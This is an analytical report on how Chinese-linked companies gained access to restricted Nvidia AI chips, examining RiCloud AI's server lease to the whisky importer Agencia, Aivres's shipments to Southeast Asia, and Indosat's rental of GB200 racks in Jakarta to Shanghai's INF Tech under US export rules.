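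Nvidia's accounts classify sales by where the direct customer is headquartered, while BIS goes by the headquarters of the ultimate parent. Nvidia therefore counts RiCloud AI as an American customer, but BIS treats it as Chinese if it wants a server shipped abroad for its own use. There is nothing improper about this, but it means a regulator could not find customers like RiCloud AI in Nvidia's reported sales to China. Nvidia's last full fiscal year also covers at most about four months of RiCloud AI's purchases.

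### GIBO, an animation company with rights in six countries

RiCloud AI's first widely announced deal was with GIBO Holdings, which runs a platform for AI-generated animation and has 72 million registered users. On December 3, 2025, GIBO announced a three-year, automatically renewing partnership to build AI data centers and cloud services in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines. GIBO plans to invest cash and other resources in RiCloud AI's expansion. In return, it gets a right of first refusal when RiCloud AI considers working with other companies in the region, and preferred status in bids for government projects.

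The release describes RiCloud AI as a leading global provider "operating or planning" more than ten data centers on five continents, with over three gigawatts of computing capacity. It also claims partnerships with more than 20 governments. RiCloud AI was then about ten weeks old, and its parent was trying to sell a data center while reporting no plans for major investments. Nearly all of that capacity must therefore have still been in planning. The release also calls RiCloud AI an "elite" partner, a term it seems to use for every company in Nvidia's cloud program. CBS found that RiCloud AI was at the preferred level, one step below elite.

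GIBO's deal does at least show that RiCloud AI was looking for customers and sites in Southeast Asia from its first months, so the lease to Agencia was not just a chance opportunity abroad. According to TechIntelPro, the two companies hoped to serve governments and regulated industries that want their data kept in their own country. The pitch does not mention Chinese companies renting computing power from abroad, but this is weak evidence that they were not intended customers, because a company would be unlikely to advertise them in an English-language press release.

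GIBO and Agencia were both small companies with no background in running data centers, and each turned to RiCloud AI within about four months of its incorporation. GIBO worked with AI, so the move was a bigger change for Agencia, a whisky importer.

### What $120 million buys

In July 2025, Agencia filed to raise up to $9 million by selling shares in the United States. Renaissance Capital's *Taiwan-based whiskey distributor Agencia Comercial Spirits files and sets terms* (2025) described its business as imported whisky and related services. ANI's statement that Agencia listed on Nasdaq "as an AI company" looks like a mistake, perhaps from conflating the listing with the AI plans, which became public after the company had presented itself to investors as a whisky business.

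On January 15, 2026, Agencia signed a letter of intent with RiCloud AI about leasing servers. Agencia announced the letter four weeks later, stressing that it was nonbinding and that the company was still evaluating the idea (Agencia Comercial Spirits, 2026). A second letter concerned a possible data center site in Indonesia. Agencia's share price rose 9.39 percent on the news, according to BriefGlance's *From Whisky Casks to AI Clusters*. The trade publication W.Media covered it under the headline *Taiwanese whisky company contemplates foray into data centers!* (2026). Later in the year, RiCloud AI and Agencia signed the lease that CBS reported.

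The price is $400,000 per server, and with eight chips in each, Agencia would get about 2,400 chips at $50,000 apiece. Sharetronic's 300 servers cost about $307,000 each, so RiCloud AI may be charging more for a lease than another company paid to buy, although the two orders may involve different models. Agencia could still have good reasons to accept. A lease spreads the cost over time, and the most valuable part of RiCloud AI's offer may be priority access to Blackwell chips, which a whisky importer could not expect to get from Nvidia.

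Agencia's hourly cost depends on how long the lease lasts. If the chips are available around the clock, it pays about $5.71 per chip per hour over a one-year lease, $1.90 over three years, or $1.14 over five. To make a profit, Agencia has to rent the chips out for more than that rate plus the cost of electricity and the building.

It is not obvious how either side can afford the deal:

| Figure | Amount | The $120 million lease is |
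|---|---|---|
| Agencia's net income in 2025 | $609,000 | 197 times as large |
| Agencia's annual revenue | About $3 million | 40 times as large |
| Most that Agencia sought to raise in its share offering | $9 million | 13 times as large |
| Yuxing's revenue in 2025 | About $8.8 million | 14 times as large |
| Yuxing's cash at the end of 2025 | About $4.6 million | 26 times as large |

With equal payments over three years, Agencia would owe $3.3 million a month, which is more than its usual annual revenue. Whisky sales can't cover that, so the money has to come from new investors, lenders or whoever rents the chips. A lender would probably want a signed customer before lending that much, so there may well be one already. CBS's findings, as ANI reports them, do not identify one.

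The lease is also only an agreement, and it does not show that Nvidia has delivered 300 servers to RiCloud AI or that RiCloud AI has passed them on.

### A data center in West Java

Indonesia is the likely destination, given Agencia's other plans. On July 17, 2026, Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced that its subsidiaries had signed agreements for the construction, network equipment and maintenance of an AI data center there. Webull's *Agencia Commercial Spirits Expands Into AI Computing Infrastructure In Indonesia* reports that the construction contract is worth $40 million to $50 million and that the site is in West Java. The network equipment costs another $10.1 million, and five years of technical support cost $1 million.

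According to ANI, Agencia's commitments to AI data center deals in 2026 total between $488 million and $598 million. It isn't clear whether this includes the lease from RiCloud AI. Even if it does, the lease and the July contracts total $171 million to $181 million, so other deals must account for more than $300 million. The lower figure for all commitments is about 800 times Agencia's 2025 net income. Some of these commitments may have conditions that let Agencia withdraw, as the letters of intent did, but the construction contract was a binding award.

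If RiCloud AI installs the 300 servers in San Jose, Agencia can rent them out over the internet and nobody exports anything. If the servers go to West Java, a shipment to a data center run by Yuxing would fail the headquarters test, but a shipment for Agencia would pass if Agencia is an independent customer, because its headquarters are in Taichung, Taiwan.

This makes the arrangement look convenient for Yuxing, but a lease is an awkward way to get around the headquarters test, because RiCloud AI would still own the servers after they left the country. BIS could argue that the servers were still going abroad for a company with a Chinese parent. Selling them outright to Agencia would have been safer. The choice of a lease is weak evidence that RiCloud AI was thinking more about income or financing than about the test, or that it didn't expect anyone to ask.

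### The same chairman on both sides

ANI's account introduces Li Qiang as Yuxing's chairman and then reports that Agencia took on its data center commitments "after Li was appointed as its chairman", treating the two chairmen as one man. This is probably right, since CBS had worked through corporate filings and had C4ADS's help, which makes a simple confusion of names unlikely. But Li Qiang is a common Chinese name, so the identification is worth checking against Yuxing's biography, which gives his age, his Singapore MBA and his years at the software company Trunkbow, whose shares left Nasdaq in 2014.

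If so, Li chairs both Agencia, which leases the servers, and Yuxing, the parent of the company that supplies them. This is mainly a problem for the two companies' shareholders, because Li would have duties to both companies, while a high price would favor Yuxing and a low one Agencia. He owns only 0.19 percent of Yuxing, so even a modest stake in Agencia might give him more to gain from a low price.

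Yuxing does disclose some deals of this kind. In March 2025 it announced that a subsidiary would lease pharmaceutical machinery to a Tibetan hospital company for about $1 million over five years. It announced the deal because Cong indirectly owned 43 percent of the hospital company. The lease to Agencia is more than a hundred times larger. Li chairs Agencia, but the Hong Kong exchange might not require the same disclosure unless Li also had a large stake in it. When Yuxing's board approved the 2025 accounts on March 25, 2026, the note on events since the end of the year covered the falling price of bitcoin and did not mention Agencia. Yuxing may have had only the nonbinding letter to report at that point.

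Agencia's independent directors were best placed to examine such a deal, but the company lost both its chief financial officer and the chairman of its audit committee weeks after announcing its AI plans. Benzinga's *Agencia Comercial Spirits Says On February 25, 2026, Appointed Liu Shihao* (2026) reports that the finance chief resigned on February 25 and the chairman on March 5. Agencia said the finance chief had no disagreement with the company. People often leave when a business changes direction, so the departures are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they meant that new people were handling the finances as the commitments grew.

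The shared chairman matters for export controls because RiCloud AI could not easily claim ignorance of what its customer planned to do with the servers if its parent's chairman was running the customer's board. But the link does not make Agencia a Chinese company under the headquarters test, because nobody has reported that Yuxing owns Agencia.

### An AI pivot, or a way around the headquarters test

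Much of this fits a small listed company pursuing a fashionable business. Agencia earned very little from importing whisky, and investors rewarded it as soon as it mentioned Nvidia. It hired a chairman who knew data centers, and he turned to a supplier he already knew. The companies announced much of their activity in press releases, which chip smugglers usually avoid. RiCloud AI had a product that was hard to get, and leasing it could help support an expensive parent company. On this account, the conflict of interest is real, but the chips go to ordinary paying customers in Southeast Asia.

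The same facts also fit a plan to put Blackwell servers abroad under a Taiwanese company's name for Chinese users. On this account, a group headquartered in Shenzhen could not export the servers to its own data center in Indonesia without a license, so its California subsidiary bought them and a friendly company with no experience agreed to take them. The openness of those involved is weaker evidence against this account than it first seems, because they could have believed, mostly correctly, that every step was legal. Until BIS's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad by remote access.

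Much of this may never happen, a possibility the coverage tends to overlook. RiCloud AI's three gigawatts were largely plans, the deal with Agencia began as a nonbinding letter, and neither side has shown that it has the money. In that case, Agencia's shareholders would have more to worry about than the officials who enforce export controls.

The evidence so far slightly favors a real but overambitious attempt to enter the AI business, mainly because a group bent on evasion had better options than a lease between two listed companies. A little new evidence could change that assessment. The most important missing fact is who has agreed to rent the 2,400 chips from Agencia. A contract with an Indonesian bank or telephone company would make the innocent explanation much more convincing. A single large Chinese customer, signed before Agencia committed to the lease, would suggest that the importer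 was there to supply a name and an address. Who paid for the servers matters almost as much. If the customer or a Chinese investor paid in advance, RiCloud AI and Agencia would look more like intermediaries than businesses taking their own risk.

Serial numbers and shipping records would show whether the servers exist and where they are. Nvidia is well placed to ask for them because RiCloud AI depends on it for software, support and the next delivery of chips.

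## Aivres, the former Inspur business in California

Aivres, the other California company in the CBS story, was called Inspur Systems until 2023. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Aivres had shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years. RiCloud AI, by contrast, may never have sent a server abroad. Both Inspur companies above Aivres in its reported ownership chain are on the Entity List, but Aivres is not, and BIS probably has no power to add it.

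### China's largest server maker

Inspur is a technology group from Jinan, in eastern China's Shandong province. Its main server business, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and now uses the English name IEIT Systems. IEIT Systems' annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 164.8 billion yuan (about $23 billion), up 43 percent in a year. Servers accounted for 94 percent of that revenue, at a gross margin of only 4.5 percent. Five unnamed customers made up 71 percent of sales, and one made up 39 percent. Some of the company's newer machines use Chinese AI chips, including one that connects 64 of them.

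American companies worked closely with Inspur for years. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Cisco and IBM set up joint ventures with Inspur to get their products through Chinese security checks more easily, while Inspur learned from their experience in foreign markets. The newspaper also described Inspur as central to Beijing's effort to replace foreign technology.

In 2020 the Pentagon listed Inspur as a company controlled by the Chinese military. Data Center Dynamics reports that Intel briefly stopped selling chips to Inspur, then resumed because the list carried no sanctions. In 2021 President Biden banned Americans from investing in Inspur.

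### The listings of 2023 and 2025

BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List on March 2, 2023, accusing it of acquiring and trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2023). It gave the same reason for listing five other organizations, including a national supercomputing research center. License applications would face a presumption of denial. BIS also extended the restriction to certain foreign-made products, which matters for Nvidia because its chips are made in Taiwan.

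The 2023 notice named the group but not Inspur Electronic, which made the servers, so suppliers could not tell whether they had to stop selling to that company. Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur* reported that the restrictions did not automatically cover Inspur Electronic, even though it shared a corporate address with the listed group. A Commerce Department spokesperson said shipments to related companies were a "red flag" because of the risk of diversion.

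BIS closed this gap two years later. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective March 25, added Inspur Electronic, four other Inspur companies in China and Hong Kong, and Inspur Taiwan. BIS made a more specific accusation this time, saying the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by seeking American goods for Chinese government or military projects. It also moved from a presumption of denial to a policy of denial for license applications, which makes approval even less likely.

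BIS described no particular purchase in either notice, and it doesn't have to prove one to list an organization. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can add an organization by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Inspur did not immediately respond to the 2025 listing and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

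The listings have not visibly shrunk the server business. Inspur Electronic's 2025 revenue was two and a half times its 2023 revenue.

### A new sign on the same offices

About two months after the first listing, Inspur Systems in California changed its name to Aivres Systems. The Wall Street Journal reported the change in March 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game*. The business kept its offices and workforce, according to a summary of the Times investigation carried by the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror.

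The name change did not affect what Aivres could legally do, because the 2023 listing did not cover subsidiaries, whatever their names. But the old name was bad for business, because exporters and banks routinely use software to check customers' names against government lists, and BIS treats a near match as a red flag. The new name would avoid the flags that Inspur Systems would have raised with every order, unless somebody looked up the company's owner.

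BIS tries to keep up with name changes by listing aliases. Its 2025 entry for Inspur Electronic includes eight, among them IEIT Systems and "Wave Electronic Information Industry", a literal translation of the Chinese name. These aliases are other names for the same legal entity, whereas Aivres is a separate legal entity.

Reuters counted about 80 additions to the blacklist in March 2025, with companies in China, Taiwan, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and none in the United States. The cuts in the Law in Action excerpt can make it seem that Aivres was among those blacklisted.

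### Who owns Aivres

Some news stories call Aivres an Inspur subsidiary, while others say Inspur owns one third of its parent company. Both can be right, because "Inspur" refers to two companies. The Journal found in corporate records that Inspur Electronic owned all of Aivres and that Inspur Group owned one third of Inspur Electronic. FilingReader's *Inspur Group Advances Major Stake Building Plan* (2025), a machine-written summary of a company filing, puts the stake held by the group and its affiliates at 32.37 percent in July 2025, when the group was buying more shares.

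| Company | Reported owner | On the Entity List? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspur Group, Jinan | – | Since March 2023 |
| Inspur Electronic (IEIT Systems), Jinan | Inspur Group and affiliates, 32.37 percent | Since March 2025 |
| Aivres Systems, California | Inspur Electronic, 100 percent | No |

A shareholder with a third of the shares can control a company when many small investors hold the rest. FilingReader calls Inspur Group the parent, and IEIT Systems states in its annual report that its controlling shareholder did not change during 2025.

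Inspur Electronic probably still owns Aivres, though this is less certain than it was in March 2025. Inspur Electronic sold one subsidiary and closed another that year, and its own listing gave it a good reason to part with an American business. A commentator quoted in Asia Times said Aivres was no longer a subsidiary. But according to PC Gamer, the Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres's parent was still one-third owned by Inspur, and Pao, summarizing the Times in September 2026, described Aivres as Inspur's US-based subsidiary.

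The ownership test would treat a foreign company as listed if listed organizations own at least half of it. When Inspur Group was the only Inspur company on the list, its one-third stake in Inspur Electronic would have fallen short of that threshold, and so would its indirect share of Aivres. Inspur Electronic was itself added to the list in March 2025. Because it owns 100 percent of Aivres, the size of Inspur Group's stake no longer matters for the test, and describing Aivres as one-third Inspur-owned understates the connection.

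Even so, if BIS reinstated the test in January 2027, it would not cover Aivres, because the test applies only to foreign companies. But it would probably cover a subsidiary that Aivres set up in Malaysia.

### $5.6 billion in shipments

The Times published its investigation on September 6, 2026. Its reporters and ImportGenius, a company that sells trade data, analyzed the shipping records. According to Pao, the reporters reviewed thousands of these records, along with corporate documents and supply contracts. They also visited sites in California, Southeast Asia and China, and spoke with over a dozen people, including government officials, executives and analysts.

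They found that from April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres sent Southeast Asian buyers advanced technology worth at least $5.6 billion, an average of more than $240 million a month. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of this. The rest, up to about $2.6 billion, may not all be Nvidia equipment, since Aivres also sells servers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

Nobody has published the number of chips, but other deals allow a rough estimate. RiCloud AI's lease works out to $400,000 per server, and Sharetronic paid about $307,000. At those prices, with eight chips in each server, $3 billion would buy between 60,000 and 80,000 chips. That is at least 25 times the roughly 2,300 chips, also in servers sold by Aivres, in the Indonesian data center that a Shanghai startup rented.

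### What trade records can show

A trade record typically gives the sender, the recipient, a description of the goods, the quantity and the declared value. With enough of these records, an analyst can show that Aivres sent machines of a given value to a particular company in Malaysia. The evidence for RiCloud AI is much weaker because its lease is only an agreement.

The total is more likely to be too low than too high, because no commercial database contains every shipment and an analyst has to leave out those whose descriptions are too vague. C4ADS (2026) similarly warns that its own figures on Nvidia chips in China almost certainly understate the true volume, because they include only chips that the available documents explicitly mention. Errors can also make the total too high. A server sent back for repair may appear twice, and if the description doesn't name the chip, the analyst has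 to infer it from the price.

Another risk is double counting. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Megaspeed got its machines through Aivres, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, so the two companies' totals probably include many of the same servers.

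The bigger limitation is that a shipping record ends with delivery, so it can't show who rents the server afterward. Finding that out takes other evidence, such as the supply contracts and site visits that the Times also used.

If the recipient sends the server on to another country, a second record may show it, provided that someone declared the goods honestly. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly a quarter of one percent of what Aivres exported to Southeast Asia. Little diversion has been documented in this way, but that doesn't mean it is rare, because smugglers have reason to keep their goods out of such records.

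### Did the machines go on to China?

Several outlets reported that the technology reached China. Eastern Mirror wrote that the exports went first to Southeast Asia, "from where they were diverted to China". Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that Inspur itself received the $5.6 billion worth of technology and that Aivres helped route the servers to China.

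Pao, in a more careful account of the same investigation, writes that the servers "ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba". The most detailed of the careful accounts, *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), reports that the equipment went to data centers and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which provide cloud computing to Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The machines stayed in Southeast Asia, and the Chinese companies used them over the internet.

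Sending a Blackwell server from Malaysia to China without a license would have broken US export rules, but renting it to ByteDance in Malaysia generally would not have, at least until the November 2026 rule. The server's location matters because its operator can disconnect a Chinese customer if the server is in Malaysia, but not if it is in Shanghai. People who worry about Chinese AI companies' access to computing power may still not care much about the distinction, since ByteDance can train a model either way.

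According to the Liberty Times, some of the buyers served Chinese companies. If the others did not, only part of the $5.6 billion worth of equipment served Chinese companies, and nobody has published an estimate of that part.

A later Times investigation did find nearly 400 restricted servers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). They ended up at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province linked to Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Even at $400,000 each, the servers would be worth about $160 million, so if all of them came from Aivres, they would account for only 3 percent of its exports.

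### Maginfra, and servers that entered China

The retellings may also have mixed up two parts of the September investigation. Besides Aivres's exports, the Times described a second supply chain that does lead into China, to a Chinese company called Maginfra. Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of them were priced like high-end AI equipment, according to the Liberty Times.

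If those 1,500 servers made up the whole $700 million, they would have cost about $467,000 each. That would be plausible for a server with eight restricted Nvidia chips, but the price alone doesn't show which chips the servers contain. Some could contain weaker chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China, or another company's chips.

Maginfra has no apparent direct corporate connection to Inspur, but the Times found indirect links. Maginfra's address is close to Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. Maginfra also has state backing. These links are suggestive, but Inspur is a very large employer in Jinan. Inspur Electronic alone has about 3,100 research staff, so any new server company in the city would probably hire former Inspur employees.

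The evidence about customers is stronger. The Times found that Chinese universities, some involved in defense research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. That suggests a working relationship between the two companies. In November 2025, Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank.

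William George, head of research at ImportGenius, told the Times that it was hard not to see signs of a state-backed network for evading export controls. But the trade data can't show who directed the purchases. It is also unclear whether any of Maginfra's servers came from Aivres. Malaysia appears in both supply chains, but it imports AI servers from many companies.

A license would make some of Maginfra's purchases legal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company had obtained a US license to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Restarts Production of H200 Chips for China, Jensen Huang Says* (2026). Maginfra has not been confirmed as one of those customers. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so a report that Maginfra holds a license is hard to check unless one of the parties confirms it.

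Even a confirmed license might explain little about Maginfra's imports. The first H200 license dates from February 2026, so it could not cover earlier ones. Chips sold under the scheme also pass through the United States on their way to China, whereas Maginfra's servers came from Malaysia. The Wire China notes that Beijing has blocked Chinese companies from importing H200s.

### The replies, and a federal inquiry

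Inspur, Aivres, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Times, and AMD declined to comment. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure all sales comply with US export rules.

That answer fits the inaccurate retellings better than the Times's findings. The servers apparently went to the companies that had bought them, so diversion was not the Times's main finding about Aivres. Nvidia knows Aivres well, but that doesn't resolve the open question of whom Aivres's customers serve. Nvidia has shown no sign of distancing itself from Aivres. In May 2026, more than a year after BIS listed Inspur Electronic, Nvidia named Aivres among more than 20 companies that had begun full production of servers with Nvidia's next generation of technology.

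Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, according to four officials who spoke to the Times on condition of anonymity. The inquiry is not itself an accusation, and it isn't clear how far it has got. The Times wrote that Aivres appeared to be using loopholes, which would ordinarily mean that it had stayed within the rules.

Investigators could still find a violation if Aivres's parent, Inspur, was the real buyer and Aivres only placed the orders. Eastern Mirror notes that US law bars any company, anywhere, from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one. Aivres can sell servers to an unrelated Malaysian company even though Inspur is blacklisted, because an exporter's owner is not a party to the sale. The offices and staff Aivres shares with the old Inspur Systems don't settle whether it was acting for Inspur, since those people worked for the California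 company all along. Emails about who chose the customers and set the prices would be much better evidence, as would records of where the money went.

### Why Aivres itself is not on the list

BIS may lack the authority to add Aivres to the Entity List, though Pao and others call the company's absence a loophole, as if BIS had overlooked it. The law BIS cited as its authority in the March 2025 notice lets it keep a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is a California company. Even if BIS listed Aivres, Nvidia could still deliver to it inside the United States.

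BIS can also fine an American exporter or take away its export privileges for breaking the rules, and it can send a letter requiring a license for particular goods or customers. It has not publicly used any of these powers against Aivres. The inquiry may not have found a violation, or it may be unfinished. Diplomacy could also have played a part, since the Times story appeared just before planned talks between the United States and China on AI.

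BIS can restrict Aivres's customers. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk that the seven companies would take part in diverting advanced chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that it did not say a diversion had occurred. Aivres now needs a license to ship a server to any of them, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

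## An Indonesian data center rented to a Shanghai company

In an article published on November 12, 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one of Aivres's sales to the final user. Aivres sold 32 racks of Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta and rented the computing power to INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal.

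### From Nvidia to Jakarta

Aivres negotiated the sale in mid-2024, according to Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a blog post that largely repeats the Journal's outline of the deal. BIS listed Aivres's direct parent in March 2025, before the racks began running.

Aivres introduced Indosat to INF Tech, and Indosat went ahead with buying the racks once INF had signed a contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai reportedly took part in the negotiations, but the university did not sign the contract. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, a Chinese-born American citizen, heads an AI institute at Fudan.

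The 32 racks hold 72 chips each, or 2,304 in total. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, or $43,000 per chip. On a call with analysts about the third quarter of 2025, Indosat's finance chief put the company's spending on AI chips that year at "around IDR 100 million". That many rupiah would be about $6,000, so the finance chief must have meant dollars, which would fit the Journal's figures.

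The table follows the chips. INF signed its contract before Aivres's sale to Indosat went through, so the paperwork ran in a different order.

| Step | Owner of the chips | Location | User | License needed in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells to Aivres | Aivres | Reportedly California | Nobody yet | No, if delivered inside the United States |
| Aivres sells to Indosat | Indosat | Shipped to Jakarta | Nobody yet | Not in practice |
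| Indosat opens the racks to INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | INF Tech, over the internet | No |
| INF Tech trains its models | Indosat | Jakarta | INF Tech | No, barring work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction |

The location in the first row is the least certain. Reporters wrote that Nvidia sold to Aivres in California, but they didn't say where the racks were assembled, and Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. If Aivres took delivery outside the United States, the headquarters test could have applied to that sale, because Aivres has a Chinese parent.

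### Why the lawyers thought it was legal

Only the shipment to Jakarta clearly needed an export license, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. Indosat, INF and Fudan were not on the Entity List.

Indosat's two main owners are Ooredoo, which the Qatari state controls, and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong. If CK Hutchison had been Indosat's ultimate parent, the sale would have needed a license under BIS's reading of the headquarters test. But Ooredoo has the slightly larger share of their joint venture, and the retellings of the Journal's story do not mention any lawyer raising the issue.

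Renting out the racks once they were in Jakarta did not move them across a border. The lawyers added one condition, that INF not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders know less about what INF does with the chips than about any other part of the arrangement.

Aivres's role in finding the customer makes this less like an ordinary sale to a phone company. But Indosat paid for the racks, kept them, and took the risk that its customer would stop paying, while INF, the Shanghai company, received only computing time. These facts weaken the argument that Indosat bought the racks for INF and that INF was the real recipient.

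Companies in this business also commonly sign customers before buying chips. The Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. One of its investors said the fund had urged him to move fast "before the rules tighten up". Similarly, Indosat's finance chief said in February 2026 that the company would spend more on AI chips only when it had won new contracts.

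Thea Kendler, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customer as well as the exporter. Without it, she said, the government was leaving companies to do their own checks. Kendler had helped run the policy that the Trump administration dropped. Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) shows that she was by then a partner at a law firm. Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented the deal, but Kendler's claim is safer because BIS can grant a license as well as refuse one.

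### What the four companies said

INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Aivres did not respond.

Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said every foreign customer goes through the same regulation, whether American or Chinese. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. That is a reasonable policy for an Indonesian company, since Indonesia has no export ban on China to enforce, but it means Indosat was not giving Chinese customers the extra scrutiny Washington might want.

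Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received any products. Those partners would be Aivres and perhaps Indosat. In its statement, Nvidia did not say whether it had also looked into INF, or knew about it when the racks shipped. Nvidia's spokesperson used the rest of the reply to attack the Biden administration's controls, saying they "ceded ground to foreign rivals".

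### What INF Tech ran on the machines

INF develops AI for finance and health. According to the company and the Journal's unnamed sources, it planned to use the racks to train models for financial analysis and scientific research, including drug discovery. The accounts of the deal do not name a model that INF trained in Jakarta or cite anyone outside the arrangement who had checked what INF was running there.

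Indosat may not know much more. A data center operator can easily see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but training a model on bank reports puts much the same load on the chips as training one on military reports. To tell the two apart, Indosat would have to inspect customers' data, which a bank or drug company would be unlikely to accept.

Fudan's role is also unclear. Its representatives may have attended because INF's founder works there, or because its researchers expected to share the machines. If the researchers did share them, the users would include people at a university that has no contract with Indosat.

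PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* also gets the location wrong. It has the racks arriving on "Chinese shores", while the other accounts place them in Jakarta. Indosat has reported rental income from the racks, which it could hardly have earned if it had sent them to Shanghai.

### The arrangement since then

Indosat has described the business to investors without naming INF. On the third-quarter call, it said its GB200 racks had gone live in September 2025 and that customers had contracted all of the capacity. More than 20 Indonesian customers were using its older Nvidia chips, while the GB200s served "global and regional" demand, which fits the Journal's account of a foreign customer.

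The capacity was still fully contracted on February 9, 2026, according to Indosat's *Q4 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company had earned $28 million from renting out AI chips in 2025, about $20 million of it in the last quarter, and expected $50 million to $60 million in 2026. Three months earlier it had forecast $65 million to $70 million. Sinha blamed the cut on supply chain delays of about one quarter. He said the contracts ran for at least five years and some would extend to seven, so a customer that started in the fall of 2025 would be committed until at least late 2030.

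If all of the income expected for 2026 came from the 2,304 GB200 chips running around the clock, each chip would earn $2.50 to $3 an hour. The actual figure is lower because the income also includes the older chips. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, Indosat would need about two years of revenue to cover the purchase price, and longer after paying for electricity and staff. One analyst on the third-quarter call said this kind of business had usually taken three years to break even.

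The publicity about INF evidently did not deter Nvidia, which has since begun a much larger project with Indosat. In August 2026 the two companies launched Zankore, an AI cloud company in Jakarta, with Ooredoo and the Finnish network equipment maker Nokia. Ooredoo is committing $800 million over five years for a 49 percent stake, and the first 200 megawatts should be ready in the first half of 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud*. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the 32 racks need about 4 megawatts, a fiftieth of Zankore's first stage. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Fortune (2026) that the effort began two years earlier, when Indosat became Nvidia's first cloud partner in Indonesia.

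Nobody has reported whether INF still rents the racks. The May 2026 guidance dealt with Chinese companies' own overseas units (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026), so it did not affect an Indonesian company with a Chinese customer. BIS's November 2026 rule does restrict such rentals.

### Does renting abroad defeat the purpose of the controls?

Critics of the deal say INF got what the ban was supposed to deny it, and on that narrow point they are right. INF could not have imported a single GB200 rack without a license, but the deal gave it the use of 32, which would have been very hard to smuggle. A rack in Jakarta is nearly as good as one in Shanghai for training a model, because the distance adds only a short delay to a job that takes weeks.

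It is less clear what the ban was meant to prevent. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) reports worries in Silicon Valley and Washington that China could use AI for hacking, surveillance and military operations. Nothing published about INF suggests that it does any of these. But if the aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, INF's line of business doesn't matter, because a better Chinese model for drug discovery would also advance Chinese AI.

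Critics also point out that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to work with the state. This is a serious reason to distrust INF's assurances about the future, but because it applies to every Chinese company, it isn't evidence that INF is doing anything wrong now. Beijing could order INF to hand over its models or run a particular job, but it has less power over Indosat, which is an Indonesian company and could not be ordered to keep the racks switched on.

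The main argument for allowing such rentals is that the chips stay outside China, with a known operator that can cut the customer off. Indosat fits this description better than most companies in this trade, and far better than Agencia, the whisky importer. Indosat has 95 million mobile customers, publishes its results and answers analysts' questions every quarter.

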